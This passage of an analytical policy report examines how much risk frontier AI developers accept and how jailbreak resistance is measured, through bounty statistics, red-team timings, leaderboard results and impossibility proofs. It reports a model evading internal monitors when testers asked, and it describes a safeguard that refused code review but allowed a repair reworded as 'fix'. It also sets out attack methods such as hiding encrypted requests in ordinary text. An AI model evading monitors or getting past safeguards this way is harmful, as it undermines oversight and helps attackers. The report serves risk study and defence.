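In the invented case, the developer must add the $5 million safeguard if the model has crossed the threshold and the safeguard is in the required set, but not if the model is still below the threshold. The rule doesn't use the probability, so the answer is the same at 1 in 100,000 and at 1 in 100. Its weakness is that someone still has to decide which safeguards are enough for each threshold, using one of the other rules or at least a judgement of how much risk may remain.

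### What the developers' own frameworks commit them to

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two thresholds, High and Critical, for each of three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. Before release, a model that reaches High must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. A model that reaches Critical must also have them during development. A group of OpenAI leaders, the Safety Advisory Group, judges whether the safeguards are sufficient, and the company's leadership makes the final decision. The framework lists what the group should consider, including the model's capability and how effective the safeguards are, but does not specify how low the risk must be to count as "sufficiently" minimized.

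By "severe harm" OpenAI means harm that kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or economic damage that runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. The hypothetical $10 billion catastrophe falls well short of that threshold. OpenAI says it set the threshold high so that the worst risks get attention in proportion to their size, and that its safeguards also address lesser harms.

The same catastrophe easily qualifies under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company published in May 2026 to explain how it meets its legal duties in California and the European Union. The framework's definition of systemic risk includes the risk that a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. OpenAI's two thresholds are compatible because the documents have different purposes, but the dollar figures differ by a factor of at least a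 hundred. Anyone who quotes "OpenAI's threshold" in a dispute therefore needs to say which document it comes from.

The 50 deaths and the $1 billion define how bad an event must be to count, but do not limit how likely it may be. HSE's limit for large accidents also starts at 50 deaths and adds a maximum frequency of 1 in 5,000 a year. OpenAI writes that it considers both the scale and the probability of harm, and that it will not deploy a model whose residual risk exceeds acceptable levels, but it gives no maximum probability. It does allow for error by treating a model as past a threshold when it cannot rule that out.

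OpenAI's release of Astra tested the Critical threshold in the company's 2025 framework. The framework set no standard for safeguards at the Critical level in cybersecurity, and committed OpenAI to halt further development until it had specified one. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI decided that Astra might have reached that level. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in some training, which followed both this decision and a separate incident where another unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Smaller-scale training continued under stricter controls. OpenAI also announced that it would revise the framework, most of which dates from 2023 according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

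On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed that Astra was Critical and said in the same post that its safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk for release. Part of the evidence was that the model refused 91.5% of requests in a set of jailbreak tests on cyberattacks, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The post gives no pass mark, so a reader cannot tell whether 85% would have been enough. OpenAI released the model two days later. Its *Safety overview* (2026) lists some weaknesses the company accepted, including that Astra could sometimes evade the internal monitors when testers told it to.

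The threshold led OpenAI to delay parts of Astra's development and release and to strengthen its protections. But the company decided how much effort was enough when the model was already delayed.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses similar thresholds, called Critical Capability Levels, and a newer set of lower thresholds for less severe risks. If a model reaches none of them, Google deems its risk acceptable. If it reaches one for misuse, Google may release it once safeguards have brought the residual risk of harm "to an acceptable level". This definition is circular, but Google lists the factors it weighs: how well the safeguards work, how widely it will deploy the model, how often related harms have happened and how bad they were, and what other public models can already do.

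Google also comes closest to ALARP. It calls proportionality central to deciding whether a safeguard has reduced risk enough, and wants safeguards to be proportionate to the expected impact of the risk, "thus balancing safety with innovation". *Edwards* gives safety more weight than an even balance would, because a safeguard can be compulsory even when it costs more than it saves. Google does not commit to giving safety that extra weight. In the invented case, at a chance of 1 in 2,000, the safeguard would cost twice what it saves. A British court might well require it, though it would fail a plain comparison of costs and benefits. Google acknowledges that its assessments will often involve some subjective analysis.

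Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) relies on argument more than measurement. At each threshold, it recommends that a frontier developer make "a strong argument" that a certain harm will not become much more likely. For a model that can help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons, the argument must show that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm by using or stealing the model. Because this standard limits the increase in risk rather than its level, applying it to the invented case would require knowing the yearly chance of catastrophe before the model came out.

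Anthropic's previous policy committed it to reducing its models' absolute risk to acceptable levels whatever its competitors did. The current policy loosens that commitment, replacing it with a list of measures Anthropic plans to take regardless of others and a list of recommendations for the whole industry that it says it cannot follow alone. Its reason is a collective action problem. If careful developers paused while others went ahead, the least careful would set the pace, and the world could end up less safe.

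That argument has some force, since the public faces the combined risk from all developers. But any developer can use it to justify a good deal of extra risk by pointing to a rival. Anthropic limits this somewhat. For the weapons threshold, it promises to keep protections at least as strong as its existing ones, including classifiers at least as robust as its first generation, and it expects to meet the industry recommendation continuously, although it will not guarantee this. It also admits that developers may differ greatly on what makes a good risk assessment, and suggests that third parties should decide which arguments are adequate.

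*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, an outside assessment by Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), found the same gap across the industry. It scored the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining a risk tolerance, meaning the most risk it will accept. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions.

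Stelling and colleagues describe what a complete framework would contain. A measurable sign of danger, such as a score on a hacking test, would trigger a measurable standard for safeguards, such as a success rate against attackers. A risk model would then show why meeting that standard keeps the residual risk below the stated tolerance. Frameworks rarely include this last step, and they can hardly do so without stating a tolerance. The company then sets its tolerance implicitly through the safeguards it chooses, and outsiders have nothing to check those safeguards against.

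These scores need some caution because SaferAI, the organisation behind the study, measured companies against its own benchmark and graded their documents, not what they do. All three companies have since published new frameworks or new versions, but the passages that define acceptable risk still give no probability.

### Whether the limit should be a public number

Levy and Perl argue for stating acceptable risk as a number. They say current practice mixes a value judgement, how much failure society will accept, with an engineering question, how often a system fails. In their scheme, a public authority first sets the acceptable probability of failure and the conditions under which the system will operate. A statistical test then puts an upper bound on the system's true failure rate. The system is certified if the bound is below the limit, and anyone can repeat the test against the same limit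 to confirm or refute the certification.

The test doesn't need access to the system's internals. It makes many small random changes to an input, records how confident the system is each time in the wrong answer it rates highest, fits a bell curve to those values, and uses the curve to estimate how likely the system is to choose a wrong answer. A second tool combines the results over many inputs and adds a margin for sampling error. On small networks, where an exact calculation is possible, the estimates came within 1% of the true probabilities. If this means one percentage point, the error could be a thousand times larger than a chance of 1 in 100,000, so the comparison is weak evidence that the estimates are accurate for very rare failures.

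The bigger problem for disputes over jailbreaks is that the method treats failures as random accidents, and Levy and Perl state that they make no claim about deliberate attacks. A system could pass with an excellent score and still fail against someone who searches for the one wording in a million that works. They demonstrate the method on an automatic braking system, where random variation is a much better model of failure. The method therefore cannot yet certify a frontier model's safeguards against misuse, but their argument for a public limit does not depend on it.

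The case against using numbers is that they would look more exact than they are. Ziosi and colleagues find no stable scientific consensus on frontier AI risks, because the technology changes so quickly. Van Lier and colleagues distinguish uncertainty, where one can at least gather evidence about the odds, from unknowns, where one cannot even list what might happen. Anthropic says it cannot yet give highly specific detail in advance about which tests will show that a model has passed a threshold, or which safeguards will then be needed. If a law set a ceiling of 1 in 100,000, developers would probably produce estimates below it, such as 1 in 200,000. A regulator would find it hard to prove those estimates wrong, and the public might mistake them for measurements.

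Van Lier and colleagues offer a criterion without numbers, under which residual risk is acceptable if it is limited, justified and open to reassessment. The last condition suits a technology whose risks come to light after release. But a company can describe the risk of almost any release as limited and justified, so this criterion needs an independent judge more than a numerical criterion does.

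The objection about precision is strong against estimates but weaker against limits. A government can state what chance of catastrophe it would tolerate without knowing the actual chance, just as it can set a speed limit without knowing how fast anyone is driving. Suppose it required the yearly chance of a $10 billion catastrophe to be below 1 in 5,000, and required developers to report a range instead of a single figure. A developer whose honest range ran from 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000 could not show that it complied. It would have to narrow the range with better evidence, or add safeguards until even the top of the range was below the limit.

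That rule would be demanding, perhaps too demanding while the ranges are so wide, but it would at least show what the two sides disagree about. In June 2026 officials and Anthropic disagreed about how much danger the jailbreak in Amazon's report had exposed, and perhaps also about how much danger was tolerable. Neither side had stated a limit, so nobody could tell how much of the disagreement was about the facts.

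## Measuring the risk that remains behind a safeguard

Whichever rule sets the limit on risk, someone has to compare that limit with evidence about the safeguards in place. Most of the evidence comes from red-teaming, in which people or programs attack a system to find its weaknesses before real attackers do. Red-teamers can prove that a jailbreak exists and roughly estimate how much work it took, but they can't prove that none exists. They also seldom learn how often a jailbreak would lead to real harm.

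### Block rates on known attacks

The easiest test is to replay attacks that people have already tried and count how many succeed. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, which describes Anthropic's newer generation of classifiers, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replayed about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. About 1.4% of the attacks got past the best version of their probe.

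Anyone with the same recordings can repeat such a test, so it is a good way to compare two versions of a safeguard. But it covers only attacks that somebody has recorded. The Fable 5 system card illustrates this limit. Anthropic reports that one outside partner sent the model harmful questions about hacking, with and without 30 public jailbreaks, and that the model complied with none of them. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, attacked the same launch version and found a new jailbreak for single questions within a few hours.

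A block rate also describes only one attempt. A 99% block rate, like that of the classifier Anthropic added for Fable 5's return, gives someone with 100 independent attempts about a 63% chance (1 − 0.99^100) of getting through at least once. If the company suspends an account after five blocked attempts, the chance falls to about 5%, but an attacker with 20 accounts can still make 100 attempts, which raises it back to 63%. So the same classifier can leave very different risks depending on how hard it is to open a new account.

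The assumption that attempts are independent is doubtful, and it can make the estimated risk too high or too low. A classifier will probably give the same verdict each time it sees the same text, so sending 100 copies may be little more likely to succeed than sending one. But someone who learns from each refusal can raise their chance of success well above 1% per attempt.

### What a search that finds nothing can prove

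Developers therefore also pay people to invent new attacks. In a study by Cunningham and colleagues, which Anthropic published in January 2026, participants in a bounty programme tried to get a guarded model to answer eight questions about weapons of mass destruction. An answer counted if it contained at least half the relevant detail that an unguarded model would give. The participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours and made about 198,000 attempts against the final system. One attack, which took 30 hours to find, got answers to more than five of the eight questions, but no attack got answers to all eight.

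Anthropic's headline result was that nobody had found a universal jailbreak, which is true if "universal" means all eight questions. But a footnote in the paper defines a universal jailbreak as one that works on a majority of the target questions in a domain, and an attack that gets answers to at least six of the eight meets that definition. The result is still impressive, but the number of universal jailbreaks found is zero or one depending on the definition.

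If each attempt to break a safeguard succeeds with probability p, the chance that n independent attempts all fail is (1 − p)^n. Setting that chance to 5% gives a p of about 3/n, which is the highest success rate consistent with the test at the usual 95% level. For 198,000 attempts without a complete success, the limit is about 1 in 66,000. The same calculation applied to hours gives a limit of about one complete success per 580 hours. This is less reassuring, because a team of fifteen people works 600 hours in a week.

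The rule assumes that future attackers will resemble the ones in the test, and Cunningham and colleagues report evidence that they may not. In the bounty programme, no one answered all eight questions in 569,000 attempts against an earlier version of the system, so by the rule the success rate should have been below about 1 in 190,000. Yet expert red-teamers outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for that version, using substantial effort and automated tools. Although the bounty figures were a fair measure of what participants could do in the time they had, they were a poor guide to what a better-equipped team could do.

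Small counts also make it hard to show that one safeguard is better than another. The previous generation of classifiers had 13 serious failures (again, more than five questions answered) in 695,000 attempts. The new system had one in 198,000 attempts, compared with the 3.7 expected at the old rate. If failures occur independently, a system with the old failure rate would do at least that well about 12% of the time. The new system is probably stronger, since its designers fixed weaknesses they had found in the old one, but the counts alone are weak evidence of that.

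### How long experts need

A more direct measure is the time a skilled team needs to find a jailbreak. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by a UK AISI researcher, reported that this time had risen from 10 minutes to 7 hours in six months for some models, though the institute had still broken every system it tested. Finding a jailbreak took it about 5 hours for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harmful content, so a single figure for a whole model can be misleading.

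According to CNAS, the institute tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026 and found a universal jailbreak within six hours. The Decoder reports that the jailbreak worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI had supplied, including tasks in which the model acts over many steps. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times. The institute could not check how well the final version worked because the version it received was configured incorrectly, so the six-hour result applies only to the earlier safeguards.

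The institute had not finished its work on Fable 5 when the model came out. The team's first jailbreak, which took a few hours, got the model to answer single questions in areas such as finding and exploiting software flaws. After about two more days of testing, the team could sometimes get the model to carry out several steps of a malicious task. It could not reliably get the model through a long task from start to finish, though it was working on changes that might achieve this.

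Anthropic said on 12 June that nobody had found a universal jailbreak. That is consistent with these findings, because Anthropic counts a jailbreak as universal only if it unblocks most or all cyber tasks. Its test tasks included building ransomware and taking over a target system, and some required long sequences of actions. A method that gets questions answered but usually fails partway through a long attack does not unblock most of those tasks.

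Someone who cares mainly about answers to questions could reasonably call the same finding close to universal. The institute's published summary doesn't use the word or give the share of questions its method unlocked, so outsiders can't tell whether the word applies. CNAS suggests recording the length of task a jailbreak can sustain separately from the number of subjects it covers, which would have made this result much easier to describe. In any case, Anthropic's statement was about what testers had found by early June, when one of the most capable teams was still making progress.

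The wording changes again in the later system card for Fable 5.1, where Anthropic reports no evidence of a "critical severity jailbreak". Severity depends on more than breadth, so a reader cannot take this as a repeat of the earlier claim.

The other tests of Fable 5's hacking safeguards were broadly reassuring, but each handicapped the attackers in some way. A public bounty drew about 100,000 attempts, or roughly 1,000 hours of work, against Claude Opus 4.8 behind similar safeguards rather than Fable 5 itself. It produced no universal jailbreak and only two task-specific ones, both for simpler tasks that also have legitimate uses. A private bounty on Fable 5 had no successes in 2,000 submissions, which by the 3/n rule is consistent with a success rate of up to 0.15%.

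Anthropic acknowledges that bounty participants could not automate their attacks through the API or return to an earlier point in a conversation after a block. Real attackers can do both. Anthropic's own automated attacker could return to an earlier point and split a task into smaller pieces. It completed 5% of a set of short hacking tasks on Fable 5, compared with 57% on Opus 4.8 and 73% on Opus 4.7, each with its usual safeguards.

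Times to bypass safeguards are hard to compare across tests. Trajectory Labs, a testing company, took five days to get Opus 4.8, behind safeguards very similar to Fable 5's, to exploit a flaw in the Firefox browser. It spent those days only adapting a method it had already developed against an earlier version. A newcomer would need longer, and someone who obtained the finished method would need almost no time. UK AISI similarly warned that the hours its testers spent on Fable 5 do not show how the model compares with others, because they had little time and had to adapt their methods to a new setting.

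### What it costs to find a jailbreak

It would be fairer to compare models by attacking them all in the same way. FAR.AI, a non-profit research organisation, attempted this in July 2026. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) assembled 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, mostly adapted from public sources, which can be combined in more than 100 million ways. They drew 1,000 combinations largely at random, and an experienced red-teamer put together another 500.

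The harmful requests covered five domains: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, and explosive threats, and hacking. To save money, the researchers first tried each combination on eight requests per domain and dropped it if it worked on fewer than four. They tested the remaining combinations on 24 more requests, and finally on all 72 in the domain. A jailbreak counted as universal if it worked on at least 75% of those 72.

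| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 expert combinations | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | more than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | more than $14,000 |

The gap between the two pairs of models is far too large to be due to chance. More than three quarters of the expert's combinations worked on Grok 4.5, and none worked on Fable 5. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), still calls the results "a floor, not a clean bill of health". The dollar figures are less certain than the ranking because they assume an attacker who already has FAR.AI's software. The $14,000 is also only a statistical lower limit, since nobody found a jailbreak whose cost could be calculated.

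Because FAR.AI drew combinations at random, the 3/n rule is more reliable here than in a bounty. No successes in 1,000 draws means that up to about 0.3% of the 100 million combinations, or 300,000, could still work. The test is therefore compatible with Fable 5 having anywhere from zero to hundreds of thousands of universal jailbreaks of this kind. An attacker drawing at random would still need hundreds of tries on average to find one, which is why the estimated cost is high. But if one attacker shared a working combination, others could use it without searching.

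The automatic scoring probably undercounted jailbreaks. In a sample of 600 responses that people also checked, it missed 23.6% of the real successes, though it rarely counted a failure as a success. If it missed successes at that rate throughout, a jailbreak that worked on 90% of requests would score about 69%, below the 75% threshold. Timm and colleagues accept that there may be more jailbreaks than they counted, but argue that the error doesn't change the comparison between models.

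A larger limitation is that FAR.AI excluded attacks that adapt to the model's responses, because running these at scale would have cost too much. Test results for GPT-5.5 show how much this can matter. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for the model, although UK AISI had found one in six hours in April. OpenAI's updates after April may explain some of the difference, but a team can also adjust its attack to the model's responses, which none of FAR.AI's 1,500 fixed combinations could do.

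### Four chatbots and four attack plans

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, asked the simpler question of whether its staff could get a usable attack plan from an ordinary chatbot. GAO's *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026), released in November, describes tests from the spring on Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini. GAO randomly assigned each chatbot to one of two scenarios, a bombing with mass casualties or an attack on the electricity grid.

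All four produced plans that GAO considered feasible, each in under 12 hours. In every case the safeguards reacted at some point, for example by refusing a request or suspending the account, but the testers got past them with common techniques. GAO checked the plans through research, surveillance and interviews with experts. The experts included the commander of a big-city bomb squad, according to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026).

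ABC News reports that the investigators ran the experiment once on each chatbot and did not reveal which one gave which result. Four successes in four tries prove that such failures were possible on all four services, but are weak evidence of how often an attempt would succeed. If an attempt were equally likely to succeed on every chatbot, any success rate above about 47% would be compatible with the result at the 95% level, since 0.47^4 is about 5%. The test also can't be used to rank the four companies.

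FAR.AI's attacks, by contrast, failed completely on the newest Claude and GPT models. The results differ partly because GAO ran its tests before Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol came out. All four companies told GAO that they had improved their safeguards since. The two tests also set different standards for success. FAR.AI required one method to work on three quarters of the requests in a domain, while GAO needed only one plan and could change its approach after each refusal. A narrow jailbreak could therefore be enough for GAO but would not count for FAR.AI. FAR.AI's measure is more relevant to a developer worried about thousands of people copying the same trick, and GAO's to a police force worried about one determined person.

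### From a jailbreak to harm

To measure risk, an analyst who knew exactly how often safeguards fail would still need to know how many people would try to misuse the model, how often the model's help would work for those people, and how often monitoring would stop them in time.

Whether the help works is the easiest of these to test. Some jailbreaks make the model's answers worse. Cunningham and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4 a set of very hard science questions, and it got 74.2% right normally but only 32.3% under one jailbreak and 49% under another. Relying on this loss as an extra layer of protection now looks unwise, because Timm and colleagues cite newer research in which the loss disappears as models become more capable. In their own tests, they checked whether answers were specific and relevant, but not whether they were accurate. GAO's checks went further, but an expert's opinion that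 a plan is viable does not show that an untrained person could carry it out.

Evidence about how many people try to misuse AI models comes mainly from monitoring. According to ABC News, Anthropic disclosed in September that users in Yemen had tried and failed to build missiles with its model's help. Timm and colleagues list cases in which lone attackers used AI models to plan shootings and bombings, and states used them for cyberattacks. These cases show that the threat is real, but they give only a minimum, since a company can't count misuse it doesn't notice. A fall in reported cases could mean that fewer people are trying or that they are hiding it better.

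A standard method that ecologists use to count fish can also estimate how much misuse monitoring misses. Suppose one monitoring system finds 40 misuse campaigns, a second finds 30, and 20 campaigns appear in both sets. The second system has caught half of the first one's cases, so if the two are independent, it probably catches about half of all cases. Since it found 30, the total would be about 60. The two systems found 50 between them, so about 10 campaigns went unnoticed. Two monitors at the same company are likely to share blind spots, however, and the true number of missed campaigns would then be higher. If a developer published such estimates, outsiders would still learn much more than they would from a list of caught offenders.

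Without such figures, honest analysts can start from the same test result and reach very different estimates of the risk. Suppose two analysts accept a red team's finding that 10% of serious attackers would get past a model's safeguards, but have to estimate the other numbers themselves. The first expects 1,000 such attackers a year, thinks 5% of those who get through could carry out an attack with the model's help, and trusts monitoring to stop 80% of these in time. That comes to 1,000 × 0.10 × 0.05 × 0.20, or one attack a year. The second expects 200 attackers a year, thinks 1% of those who get through could carry out an attack, and trusts monitoring to stop 95%. That comes to 200 × 0.10 × 0.01 × 0.05, or one attack in a hundred years.

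UK AISI's results on Fable 5 allow the same kind of disagreement. An official could point out that a small team got useful answers within hours and parts of an attack within days, and was still improving its method. A hostile intelligence service can spend months. Anthropic could reply that one of the best teams in the world, with access before release, could not reliably complete a single long attack, and that a real attacker would also have to escape log review. Both descriptions are accurate, but the official is thinking of a patient state, while Anthropic is thinking of a larger number of less skilled criminals. The test was too short to show what the patient state could do.

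Sometimes the parties don't even agree that a jailbreak has happened. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that a hacker claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5 shortly after its launch and that Anthropic said it wasn't a real jailbreak. Testers can prevent much of this disagreement by settling beforehand which tasks count, how complete an answer must be, what tools the attackers may use and how long they have. If the government and Anthropic had agreed before the release that the institute should have, say, four weeks to complete one long attack, both would have known what a failure would mean. They would still have had to decide whether an attacker who needs more than four weeks is a tolerable risk.

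## Whether a developer can block every jailbreak

A test can prove that a jailbreak exists, but a developer that says nobody can block every jailbreak is making a larger claim about what any amount of further work could achieve. That claim could mean three things. A perfect safeguard might be impossible in principle. It might be impossible with present methods, which could change within a year. Or developers might know how to block every dangerous request, but only by removing functions that people need, in which case the developer is objecting to the loss of those functions.

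### What the impossibility proofs cover

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove that for some models, no fast filter can catch every harmful prompt. The group includes the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser. They assume that the filter has much less computing power than the model, since otherwise a developer could simply use the filter in place of the model. The filter must also let nearly all harmless prompts through, because a filter that blocks everything is trivially safe. The attack then works in four steps:

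1. The attacker encrypts a forbidden request. The key is the answer to a time-lock puzzle, a calculation with a set number of steps that nobody can skip or divide among many computers.
2. The attacker disguises the puzzle and the encrypted request as ordinary text. A text generator normally picks each word partly at random, so the attacker lets the encrypted data make those picks. Encrypted data looks random, so the prompt reads like any harmless prompt from the same generator.
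3. The filter would have to solve the puzzle to discover the request, and it runs out of time.
4. The model has more time. It recovers the data from the choice of words, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and carries it out.

The attacker needs little computing power because whoever sets the puzzle knows a shortcut. A toy version of the puzzle is to start with 2 and square it ten times, each time keeping only the remainder after dividing by 77. The answer is 16. Someone who knows that 77 is 7 × 11 can subtract one from each prime and multiply the results, 6 × 10, to get 60. Dividing the exponent, 2^10 or 1,024, by 60 leaves a remainder of 4, and 2^4 is 16. A real puzzle needs far more squarings and uses primes so large that nobody can work them out from their product. The proof assumes no method is faster than repeated squaring for someone who doesn't know the primes.

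It also needs a model that checks for hidden messages and follows them. Ball and colleagues construct one in theory and concede that its behaviour may be contrived, but they reply that contrived weaknesses have become real before. In 2016, attackers stole over $60 million from contracts on the Ethereum blockchain by exploiting a flaw that experts had once regarded as a theoretical edge case.

Nobody has shown that Fable 5 decodes messages in this way. Someone attacking an ordinary model would have to explain the decoding in the prompt, where a filter could read it. The theorem also covers only filters without access to the model's internals, which Fable 5's probe has. Ball and colleagues conclude that filters outside a model cannot make it safe, which is a reason to build probes like this one.

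They prove a similar result for filters that check answers, even filters with more computing power than the model. For that proof they construct both the model and the harm, and an answer counts as harmful because of a message hidden in it. They acknowledge that filtering answers is easy when the harm is easy to recognise. A complete piece of ransomware is fairly easy to recognise. Their own example of a harder case is a business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending the exclusion of certain clients.

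*Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Avnery and colleagues, 2023) makes an earlier argument about the model itself, with no filter around it. The paper treats a model as a mixture of two sources of text, one well behaved and one badly behaved. Training reduces the weight of the bad source but may not remove it. Each sentence in a prompt that is more typical of the bad source than of the good one shifts some weight back to the bad source.

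Suppose training has reduced the bad source's weight to one in a million, and each sentence of the attacker's prompt is 100 times more likely to come from the bad source than from the good one. After three sentences the two sources have about equal weight, since 100^3 is a million. After four, the bad source outweighs the good one by about 100 to 1. If training had made the starting weight another thousand times smaller, the attacker would need only one and a half more sentences.

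In the general formula, the prompt length that guarantees success grows with the logarithm of 1/α, where α is the bad source's starting weight. It shrinks as the two sources become easier to tell apart. Training that lowers α therefore forces the attacker to write a longer prompt, but it stops the attack completely only if α reaches zero. Placing an instruction to behave well before the user's text also increases the length the attacker needs, roughly in proportion to the length of the instruction.

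Wolf and colleagues tested the idea on Meta's Llama 2 models. Nobody can extract the bad source from a model, so the researchers fine-tuned a copy to behave badly and used its text as the attack. About three sentences were enough to make a chat model disagreeable, which is very different from getting a frontier model to plan and carry out an attack on a bank. Someone attacking a closed model also has no badly behaved copy of it to generate the prompts. Even if a suitable prompt exists, the attacker has to find it and get it past any classifier.

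Each proof leaves out much of what protects a real system. Ball and colleagues study filters around a model that nobody can trust, while Wolf and colleagues study a trained model without filters. Fable 5 combines training with filters and other layers, and neither paper proves that this combination must fail. The proofs give some reason to expect jailbreaks, but they don't show that perfect safeguards are impossible for a particular product.

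### What present methods can achieve

Experience is better evidence than either proof. By 2025 the UK AI Security Institute had broken every system it had tested. The security expert Bruce Schneier reported in *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026) that someone had bypassed the model's restriction on cyberattacks within days. This is evidence that a developer can't block every jailbreak, though one found quickly may still be minor.

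On 12 June Anthropic wrote that it suspected perfect resistance to jailbreaks "is not currently possible for any model provider", and that someone would probably find universal jailbreaks eventually. The record supports this claim about present methods well. By 30 June Anthropic was describing full robustness as "probably impossible" for any AI model, with no time limit. No one has proved this broader claim, but because Anthropic included "probably", it is at most a modest overstatement.

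OpenAI also assumes that more jailbreaks will be found. For GPT-5.6, it ran an automated search for universal jailbreaks that used computing time equal to over 700,000 hours, or about 80 years, on one Nvidia A100 chip. It planned to continue the search after release. When people report jailbreaks, OpenAI reproduces them, fixes them and tests again.

According to Davies, models resist jailbreaks better because developers invest in safeguards, not because the models are more intelligent. Scores on capability tests explain only about 10% of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). If that pattern holds, developers cannot expect the problem to disappear as models get smarter, but they can improve resistance a great deal by working on it. Davies also warns that attacks become more sophisticated as defences improve, so a safeguard that stops today's attackers may not stop next year's.

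Some experts have become more optimistic about blocking jailbreaks. Adam Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, has worked for a decade on making AI systems withstand attacks. According to *Is Offense or Defense Dominant*, an interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, he was until recently fairly pessimistic about building effective defences against people who want to use AI to cause as much harm as possible. Newer models partly support this optimism. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra resists jailbreaks significantly better than GPT-5.6 Sol, including over longer tasks, which it attributes partly to new training techniques. The models were first released less than three months apart, so assessments of what "present methods" can achieve go out of date quickly.

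### When fixing a flaw means finding it

Better methods may not help when the same request serves an attacker and a defender equally well. Amazon's researchers found such a case in June, when Fable 5 refused to review code for security issues but agreed to fix it. As Fortune explains, the model had to find the flaws to repair them.

Suppose a program stores a visitor's name in a space for 64 characters but never checks the length. A longer name spills into neighbouring memory, which may let an attacker take control of the program. A model asked to fix the code adds a line that rejects names over 64 characters. Anyone who compares the two versions can see where the weakness was and attack every copy that still lacks the new line. In *The Once And Future Fable #3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz describes this as the theory behind the alleged jailbreak, and doubts that it helps an attacker much.

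The test for the repair can likewise be used for defense or attack. A script sends the program a 65-character name to check that the program now rejects it. The same script triggers the flaw in an unrepaired copy. A classifier that reads only the code, the request and the answer cannot distinguish the two uses, because they differ in who controls the program and what the user intends to do. For open-source software, having the code doesn't establish either, since anyone can download it.

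Moussouris concludes from this that Amazon had not bypassed a safeguard. Defenders find flaws, fix them and test the fixes every day, and Moussouris calls help with this work the most valuable thing an AI model can do for defensive security. On this view, removing the ability from any capable model would make it worse at repairing software. Moussouris told Axios that defenders cannot keep up with attackers unless all AI models can help in this way. Anthropic asked for this assessment, but Willison (2026) quotes an article in The Atlantic in which Moussouris says that Anthropic is not paying her.

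Moussouris had seen the problem before, when she served on the US expert group that spent years renegotiating export rules on "intrusion software". The Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement among governments on export controls, had added the rules in 2013, in wording so broad that it also covered reporting flaws and responding to attacks. The rules eventually gained exemptions for defensive activity. The negotiators had to look at the purpose of the work because they could not separate attack from defense by describing the software.

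The argument also counts against Anthropic's original safeguard. Fable 5 refused to review the code but agreed to fix it. If finding the flaws was dangerous enough to justify the first refusal, it should have refused the second request too. If the repair was harmless, refusing the review was a false positive. Either way, the safeguard responded more to the wording of the request than to its danger. A user could get past it by changing "review" to "fix", so it provides little protection even if Anthropic defends it as a deliberate safety margin.

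Tom's Hardware points out that Anthropic's later classifier has a similar limit. It recognises the kind of request in Amazon's report and sends it to Opus 4.8, but Fable 5 can still identify the flaws, and someone may find another way to ask it to. Moussouris's prediction that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour therefore looks more plausible than the 99% block rate suggests.

Harmful use is easier to recognize from content at later stages of an attack. A repaired line of code is ambiguous, but a program that exploits several flaws together, takes over a server and hides the evidence has far fewer innocent uses. Anthropic treats a search for flaws as ambiguous and a chain of exploits as harmful. Amazon's researchers had to turn the model's answers into scripts by hand, so an attacker using their method would still have had to do most of the later work. A developer can therefore let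 a model repair code and still block much of the later work. The main risk is that an attacker, such as a state intelligence service, is already skilled enough to build the rest.

Whether "fix this code" counts as a jailbreak depends partly on what one thinks the safeguard was for. Washington Examiner's *Anthropic meeting with White House to resolve Mythos and Fable AI restrictions* reports, citing Politico, that Amodei argued in three phone calls that the bypass did not let anyone use the model without its guardrails. Zvi sets out the best reply to this kind of argument, though he rejects it. The reply is that if a bear gets out of its cage and eats only two flowers, the worrying part is that it got out. By that reasoning, the easy flaws in Amazon's demonstration would matter less than the possibility that the same request works on hard ones.

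Zvi proposes an experiment that could settle whether the request "fix this code" gives users access to Fable 5's dangerous abilities. It would use valuable, unrepaired software in which Mythos has found and exploited a flaw that weaker models could not. Testers who don't know where the flaw is would try to build an attack, some by using "fix this code" on Fable 5 and others with Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. If the Fable 5 group did clearly better, the request would have given them that access. Anthropic's published comparison doesn't answer the question, because it used the flaws in Amazon's report, which weaker models could also find.

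A developer could avoid the problem altogether by blocking every request to find, repair or test a security flaw. This would be technically simple, so the objection to it has to be that the model would lose too much of its usefulness. Because security flaws are a kind of bug, the model would become much less useful for ordinary programming as well as for defence.

### A higher standard that stops short of perfection

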